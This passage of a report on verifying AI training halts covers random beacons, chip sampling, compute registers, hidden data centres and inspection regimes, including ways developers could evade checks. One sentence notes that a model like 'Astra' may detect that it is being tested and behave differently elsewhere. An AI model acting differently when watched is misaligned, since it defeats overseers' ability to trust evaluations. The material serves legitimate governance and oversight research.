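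4. **Compute the result.** At noon the value appears, and anyone can work out whether the run must halt.
5. **Publish it.** The verifier posts the entry, the signed value and the calculation together, so that outsiders can repeat every step.

A sample value from the documentation of Filecoin, a data storage network that uses drand, shows how step 4 works. The value begins 3439d92d in hexadecimal, where digits run from 0 to 9 and then from a to f. The first four digits, 3439, equal 13,369 in decimal, and dividing that by the 65,536 possible values gives 0.204. A 5% draw halts the run if this fraction is below 0.05, which covers every value that begins with 0000 to 0ccc. The sample is above that, so the run continues. A value beginning 0a51 would give 0.040, and the run would have to halt.

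The way a random number is converted into a result can bias the draw. *On-Chain Randomness Gotchas* (Ajienka, 2025) describes the common mistake of taking a random number from 0 to 255 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 100. Remainders from 0 to 55 can each come up in three ways, and the rest in only two. A scheme that halted runs on remainders below 5 would therefore stop 15 in 256, or 5.9%, instead of the intended 5%.

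If several runs are due for a draw at the same time, the verifier can hash the beacon value with each run's registration number to give each run its own result. For a joint halt of all developers, the verifier leaves out the registration numbers.

The rules also need to cover a beacon that fails to produce the named value. The verifier should wait for the named round, however late, because its value can't change. If the verifier used the next available value, an attacker who knew the first one early could block it and get a second draw. The run should pause during the wait so that the developer gains nothing from the delay. Algorand's *Usage and Best Practices for Randomness Beacon* also tells software developers to plan for a beacon shutting down, so the registration should name a substitute beacon.

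A randomness beacon's cryptography must be replaceable, because OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. A large quantum computer would also break the type of signature that drand uses (Aryaethn, 2026, *Post-Quantum RANDAO*).

### How a developer could get around a fair draw

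A developer that can't rig the draw may still be able to avoid it or get another chance at it.

**Splitting a run.** Suppose developers have to register only runs above 100 units of computing. A developer that wants 300 units could do four runs of 75, each starting from the weights the last one produced, and register none of them. Even if it had to register them all, a halt would stop only one piece. A run should therefore inherit the computing behind any weights it starts from or merges, so that the second piece reaches 150 units and must be registered. The draws after each fixed amount of computing should count this inherited total. A chance of about 0.51% for each tenth of the run gives 5% overall, and a halt should cover every piece. This works only if the verifier can find unregistered runs.

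**Registering again.** Ajienka describes a coin-flip game on a blockchain in which players can cancel any bet they lose. A developer could do much the same by abandoning a halted run and registering it under another name. If the halt came early, the developer would lose almost no work, and the chance of two halts in a row is 0.25%. It could also register five near-identical runs in advance and train one that is not halted.

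A simple rule gives each developer, together with any companies under the same ownership, one place in each size class. A halt closes that place for a fixed period, such as six months. This avoids the arguments about which runs count as similar that arise if a halt order also covers similar runs, as suggested earlier. If the developer abandons a run voluntarily, its next run in that class inherits any flags and the higher odds that go with them. A halted developer could still move to a smaller class, but would probably get a weaker model. The drawback is that a developer with two quite different runs of the same size would have to do one after the other.

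If draws come after fixed amounts of computing, a developer can end a run just before the next one. The remedy is a final draw before anyone may use the model, with odds proportional to the computing done since the previous draw.

A developer could also rig a draw by choosing when to report reaching it. If the draw used the beacon value for that moment, the developer could watch the values, which appear every three seconds, and report as soon as it saw a harmless one. The verifier should record when the report arrives and use the beacon value published an hour later.

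### Public draws and secret ones

Surprise inspections need more secrecy than random stops, but the verifier could still use a public beacon. Every morning at six, the beacon's value would determine whether inspectors visit that day, with a chance of 3 in 84, and which eight of the 20 clusters they inspect. They would arrive at nine. No insider could sell the dates, since nobody would know them before six that morning, and everyone could see if the verifier skipped a visit. But the developer would get three hours' warning, which is enough to stop a forbidden task and perhaps delete some logs.

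If the list of dates is secret, the developer gets no warning. The verifier could publish a cryptographic hash of the list before the run and reveal the list afterwards, which would prove that it had kept to its plan. But anyone who saw the list could sell the dates for all twelve weeks.

A verifiable random function largely avoids both problems. It turns an input into a random-looking number that only the holder of a secret key can compute, along with a proof that anyone can check using a public key. Each morning the verifier would apply the function to that day's beacon value and learn privately whether to send inspectors. A corrupt employee could then leak that day's visit but no later ones. After the run, the verifier would publish all 84 proofs, and the developer could confirm that inspectors had come on exactly the days the function selected. Kavousi and colleagues describe a similar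 idea for blockchains, in which the participant chosen to lead learns this before anyone else and can prove it later.

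## What outside verifiers would have to check

A random draw can halt only the runs entered in it, and a halt achieves little if the run restarts in another building. An outside verifier therefore has to check whether developers have declared every large run, whether the declared run is the one under way, whether the evidence behind a flag is genuine, and whether a halted run has stopped and not resumed elsewhere. The same questions apply to random checks, and sampling can greatly reduce the work of answering all of them.

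### How a small sample can expose a large run

Nobody can examine every chip in a large data centre. Suppose a share x of a developer's chips holds evidence of a forbidden run, and inspectors pick m chips at random. Each pick misses the evidence with probability 1 − x, so the chance that at least one pick finds it is

1 − (1 − x)^m.

If 1% of the chips hold evidence, inspectors who check 69 chips at random have an even chance of finding some. They need to check 299 for a 95% chance, because 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

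| Share of chips holding evidence | Samples for a 50% chance | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many chips the developer owns. The same 299 samples work for 10,000 chips or a million, as long as 1% of them hold evidence. But a run of a given size takes up a smaller share of a larger stock, so catching it takes more samples. The formula also understates the odds of detection when inspectors check a large part of the whole. For eight clusters out of 20, it gives 34%, when the true figure is 40%.

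The idea of sampling AI chips in this way comes from Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a DeepMind language model, also proposed a way to make chips hold evidence in the first place:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the part of the model's weights that is in the chip's memory, and stores a hash of the copy.
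2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, including the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. The developer produces the transcript behind each hash, and the verifier repeats parts of the training to see whether it leads to those weights.

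Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to sample for a 90% chance of catching a training run, if each chip saves a copy about every ten days. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would need only ten H100 chips for a year. If the developer had 1,000 of these chips, the run would use 1% of them, and inspectors would have to sample 243 chips a year. If it had 100,000, they would have to sample 24,300. For a run about 30 times larger, they would need only 771 samples from the same 100,000 chips. Small runs therefore take far more sampling to catch than the largest ones.

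Shavit assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and training runs of about 10²⁵ calculations. Catching such runs would take about 232,000 chip samples a year, or 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Doubling the number of chips would roughly double the number of inspectors needed.

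### Have developers declared every large run?

Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so they need a register. New chips are the easiest to register because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production at any factory where inspectors couldn't do this.

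Chips already sold are harder to check. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think owners can be found for many of the chips without a known owner, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore have at most roughly a million chips, which isn't reassuring because a run like Astra's probably takes about 100,000.

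MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility. Each country would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

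Developers would have to report any run above 10²² calculations before it began, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ calculations. A cluster at the 16-chip limit for unregistered clusters would take about a week to do 10²² calculations and two years to do 10²⁴, so it couldn't do a large run quickly.

#### Finding hidden data centres

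Outside verifiers can find a large data centre by its heat and electricity use. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need a building of about 2,000 square metres with rows of cooling towers beside it, which is unusual enough to notice in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below that. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a 100-chip installation fits inside a 12-metre container.

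Electricity records have similar limits. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts, which is hard to draw from a power grid unnoticed. But a reactor like those on aircraft carriers could supply that much off the grid. A 10-megawatt load could equally belong to a factory or a cryptocurrency mine.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that an owner could hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They stress that their 10,000-chip limit for ordinary sites rests on one open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that these focus mostly on monitoring known chips, although hidden chips are the problem most likely to become unmanageable.

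#### Runs spread over many small sites

A developer might also spread one run across many clusters, each too small to require registration. The draft treaty already forbade this, but its definition of a cluster counted computing speed and ignored memory, which made such a run easier to hide. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of these runs and a corrected definition. Under that definition, clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would have to register even if their computing speed is below the limit.

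In the simulation, the lower threshold nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. MIRI expects such a run to need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who might report it. The figures are extrapolated from smaller published experiments, since nobody has tried distributed training on that scale.

Any limit on computing also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training job that would take 16 chips two years now would take them eight months a year later at the slower rate, or 12 days at the faster one. Chips are also spreading to more countries, and some governments may keep theirs in military data centres that they won't open to a rival. Registers are much easier to start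 before that happens.

#### Watching the research as well

The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which is harder to verify than computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help. Eight would help find or prevent secret projects, 12 would apply to declared organisations, five would check what declared chips are doing, and three would keep dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading. The 28 include whistleblower rewards, interviews, sting operations and automated code reviews.

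Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, partly because research can start small. Scher cites an analysis that found about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so researchers eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

A random-stop scheme that lets most runs finish wouldn't have to ban research, so it could do without many of these mechanisms. It would still have to lower its registration threshold as algorithms improved, and the verifier would have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

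#### People who know about the run

Large secret projects need many people, and any of them may talk. Researchers at RAND and other institutions counted the contributors named in papers on several models, including 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes regular private meetings between verifiers and employees, so that a whistleblower doesn't stand out by asking for one.

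Scher takes as a model the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But AI systems are doing more and more of the research, so a secret project may need fewer people, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

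### Is the declared run the one under way?

The developer in the imaginary run might declare permitted training on all 20 clusters but use one for forbidden hacking tasks. The verifier has to confirm that the declared work took place and that it accounts for nearly all of the computing the chips did.

#### Repeating a sample of the work

The most direct check is to repeat some of the training. Repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original run, so verifiers repeat short stretches chosen at random, as in the scheme for outsourced training.

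A developer won't hand its data and weights to a rival, so Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the work in a small data centre that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and runs the chips, while the developer controls what information leaves the building, so in principle only the result gets out.

A dishonest developer may be able to construct a false record that passes the repeat test. Researchers have proposed further tests to detect such records, but Baker and colleagues still list this among the open problems. The company Amodo Design is developing the method commercially, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*.

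#### Signed reports from the chips

Chips could instead record their own work. With a feature called secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which can log the chip's work and sign the log with a secret key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes designs that could also prove that a chip did not do something, such as training, by accounting for all the computing it did.

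A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run a program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of it. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it to test an AI model confidentially in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand a government that wanted to cheat. The chips sit in the developer's building, and researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading manufacturers. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's security features. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

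#### Recording what enters and leaves

A verifier that distrusts the chips can monitor the cables instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It hashes everything that passes and sends only the hashes to the verifier, so the developer keeps the data.

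The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the developer must deliver the matching data to a secure facility, where a computer repeats the declared work and compares the results. If the developer has misreported 0.1% of its records, checking 3,200 at random has a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however much traffic there was. An optical splitter lets the developer see every signal sent to the verifier and confirm that only hashes leave.

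The device can't detect a forbidden run inside the building. It makes the results hard to get out, which helps little if the developer plans to use the model on site. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have published only a design.

#### Adding up the electricity

Power meters offer a rougher check. The verifier estimates how much electricity the declared work should take, then compares that with what the chips used. Extra work on one cluster in 20 would add at most 5% to the total, so the estimate would have to be more accurate than that. Meters would not reveal forbidden work done in place of permitted work of the same size. The verifier could catch that only by repeating samples of the work.

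Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers of verification. They intend each layer, if fully built, to be enough by itself.

| Layer | What the verifier relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip did | Hackable, and hard to repair once built |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
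| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements, plus repeated samples of the work | Imprecise, and needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from employees | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Outsiders can't easily check the findings |

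The first three layers will probably remain possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress, but the last three could start quickly. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) gave similar grades in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rating inspections, whistleblower channels, espionage and the tracking of chip shipments as highly ready, in-house auditors as moderately ready, and monitoring through hardware built into the chips as the least ready. According to Free Times, the American government still doesn't consider the tools mature enough for a treaty.

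Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each had a 30% chance of exposing a forbidden run, and their failures were independent, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. That is just short of the 67% needed to deter the developer with G = 10 and K = 5. But a government that gave the work to a few carefully chosen people would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and spying at once. A cheat will also choose the easiest way round the checks, so three good checks on declared chips would miss a run in a hidden data centre.

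### Is the evidence behind a flag honest?

A flag makes a run more likely to be stopped, so the developer would want a dangerous model to pass, and a hostile official might want a harmless one to fail. A verifier has to know which model was tested, how the test was run, and whether the result reflects what the model can do.

The developer could submit an earlier, weaker copy of the model. Under MIRI's draft treaty, officials could ask for copies of a model at any point in a monitored run, and could order a pause if they saw worrying abilities. They could use Shavit's hashes to confirm that a copy is genuine, because its weights have to match what the chips recorded at the time. A public beacon could determine which day's copy to test, so that neither side could pick a convenient one.

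The test questions need to stay secret too, or the developer could train the model to pass them. Baker and colleagues suggest running the tests through Confidential Computing or in the jointly guarded data centre. The developer could confirm that only a short result came out, perhaps just "pass" or "fail", which leaves almost no room to smuggle out the weights.

These methods can prove that a particular model got a particular score, but not that the score is a good measure of the danger, since a model like Astra may detect that it is being tested and behave differently elsewhere. Scher thinks test results can show only that a matter needs further investigation.

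Some flags could depend on how the developer trained the model rather than how it behaves. A verifier might raise the odds for any run with a large share of hacking tasks in its training data, and a model can't hide those tasks by behaving well. Shavit and two co-authors have proposed ways to verify which data went into a model, but Scher says these methods still need research before anyone can use them.

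#### People who watch from inside

Permanent inspectors could also see how staff produced the evidence. The American nuclear regulator has had resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes similar auditors for AI companies. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only possible violations, which would keep trade secrets from human inspectors. The verifier would have to check that the review happened every time and that nobody had tricked the AI system.

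A cheaper option is to have at least five employees from different departments sign a statement that no forbidden research is going on. US law makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher expects signatures to do little to stop a skilled and determined cheat.

Protecting against false flags requires much the same records. If the verifier keeps the exact model copy and the sealed questions, a tribunal can repeat a disputed test. Neither the developer nor the official who raised the flag should be the only one holding the evidence.

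When evidence remains ambiguous, Baker and colleagues would have the verifier respond in steps. It could ask for clarification, investigate one part of the company, demand closer monitoring, temporarily pause some clusters or impose a partial penalty. In a random-stop scheme, each step that left doubts unresolved could slightly raise the weekly odds of a stop, giving the developer a reason to clear them up quickly.

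### Has a stopped run really stopped?

Inspectors can easily confirm that a whole data centre has stopped. The operator cuts the power at a single point, and the inspectors check the meters, install tamper-evident cameras and come back unannounced. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort that still works when every subtler check has failed.

A randomly drawn stop should usually halt one run and leave the developer free to use its chips for other work. The verifier therefore has to tell training apart from running a finished model. Power use and network traffic often differ between the two, but Baker and colleagues consider these patterns too coarse to distinguish them on their own.

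Verifiers can keep sampling chips after the halt. If the developer secretly resumed the run on 1% of its monitored chips, 299 random samples would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, once those chips had saved fresh copies. Resuming under another name wouldn't help the developer, because the new run's transcript would have to show which weights it started from.

#### The copies nobody can account for

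The verifier can't confirm that a developer has deleted the halted model, so even a developer that has erased every copy can't prove it to a rival. Training leaves many copies on many chips, and the weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive. *The Closing Window* calls verified deletion an unsolved problem.

The verifier therefore has to watch for anyone using the copies. Suppose a run on 100,000 chips is halted after eight of its twelve weeks, and the developer has a hidden cluster of 10,000 similar chips. Finishing the run there would take 40 weeks. If monitors make discoveries at a rate of 0.056 a month, the highest that Gan's two countries would pay for, they have about a 40% chance of finding the cluster in that time. That would deter a developer with G = 10 and K = 40, for whom a 20% chance of being caught is enough.

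If the halt came with one week left, the hidden cluster would need only ten weeks, and the chance of discovery would fall to 12%. Late halts are the hardest to confirm and to accept, which is a reason to hold draws from the start of a run and to keep watching for longer after a late halt.

An unfinished model may also be dangerous without further training. Training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it can take only a few. If the model had already learned to find software flaws by week eight, someone might be able to use it on a hidden server that satellites could not detect. To confirm that nobody is using the model, verifiers would have to rely mostly on insiders and intelligence, or on monitoring every cluster able to run it, which would be far more intrusive than monitoring training.

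A developer could also pass the weights to another company or country. To deal with such collusion, Shavit suggests sampling as if a single developer owned all the world's chips. This takes many more samples, so it is practical only for the largest runs.

### What inspections give away

Every check discussed so far shows the verifier something the developer would rather keep private. Arms control negotiators faced this problem in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed visits to suspicious sites. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. More visits would have given more assurance, but also more chances to spy. The treaty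 that followed did not ban underground tests.

Suppose, for illustration, that instruments recorded 30 ambiguous tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and that inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would have had a 10% chance of exposing the test, and seven visits 23%. The basic condition for deterrence would then have required a penalty worth more than nine times the gain from testing if there were three visits, and more than 3.3 times if there were seven. Whether the extra visits justified the extra spying was a political judgement, as War on the Rocks says of both numbers of visits.

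Some technologies are easier than others to inspect without revealing much else. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI data centres fall between the two. They're large and use a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve paying customers, a secret military project and a forbidden training run. Even a list of which chips were working on which days could show a rival how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. AI increases this risk because it lets rivals extract more information from the same records, including old ones that looked harmless when the country handed them over.

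War on the Rocks suggests designing the monitoring so that the inspected side can verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The optical splitter in Cankaya and colleagues' device does this for one cable. It is still a conjecture that anyone could do it for a whole national system against an opponent with a government's resources.

Random sampling exposes fewer secrets, because inspectors see a few hundred chips instead of all of them. It also prevents inspectors from choosing a site because it has the most interesting secrets. But the verifier can't use its suspicions to decide where to look, so most random visits will go to innocent sites.

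#### Random visits and accusations

At some plants that make reactor fuel, IAEA inspectors make random visits at short notice. Operators regularly declare their nuclear material before they know whether an inspector is coming, so they can't adjust the figures to suit the visit. An AI developer could similarly file hashes of its training records every day and learn only afterwards which day's records the verifier wants to see.

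The IAEA also uses sealed cameras and checks a plant's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues suggest both for data centres. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for the right to do the same in the United States, and inspectors carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of START I.

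The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member that suspects another of cheating demand a short-notice inspection of any site in that country, which can't refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this right. Demanding an inspection amounts to accusing another government of cheating, and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. Choosing visits by lot avoids such an accusation, so the verifier can make them routinely.
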